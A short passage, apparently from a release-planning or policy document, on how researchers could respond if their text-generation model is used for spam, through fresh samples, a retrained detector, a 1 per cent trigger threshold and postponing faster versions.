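| Hold back a faster sampler or a stronger version | None, but the developer doesn't add to the problem |

New samples and a retrained detector are probably the most useful response, so the researchers should keep some time and computing budget for them after the release. They should also decide in advance what would prompt them to act. For example, they could agree to act if a mail provider traces more than 1 per cent of its spam to the model. They would then fine-tune a copy on those messages, send the provider fresh samples within two weeks, and postpone any faster version until the retrained detector also works on the copy's output.
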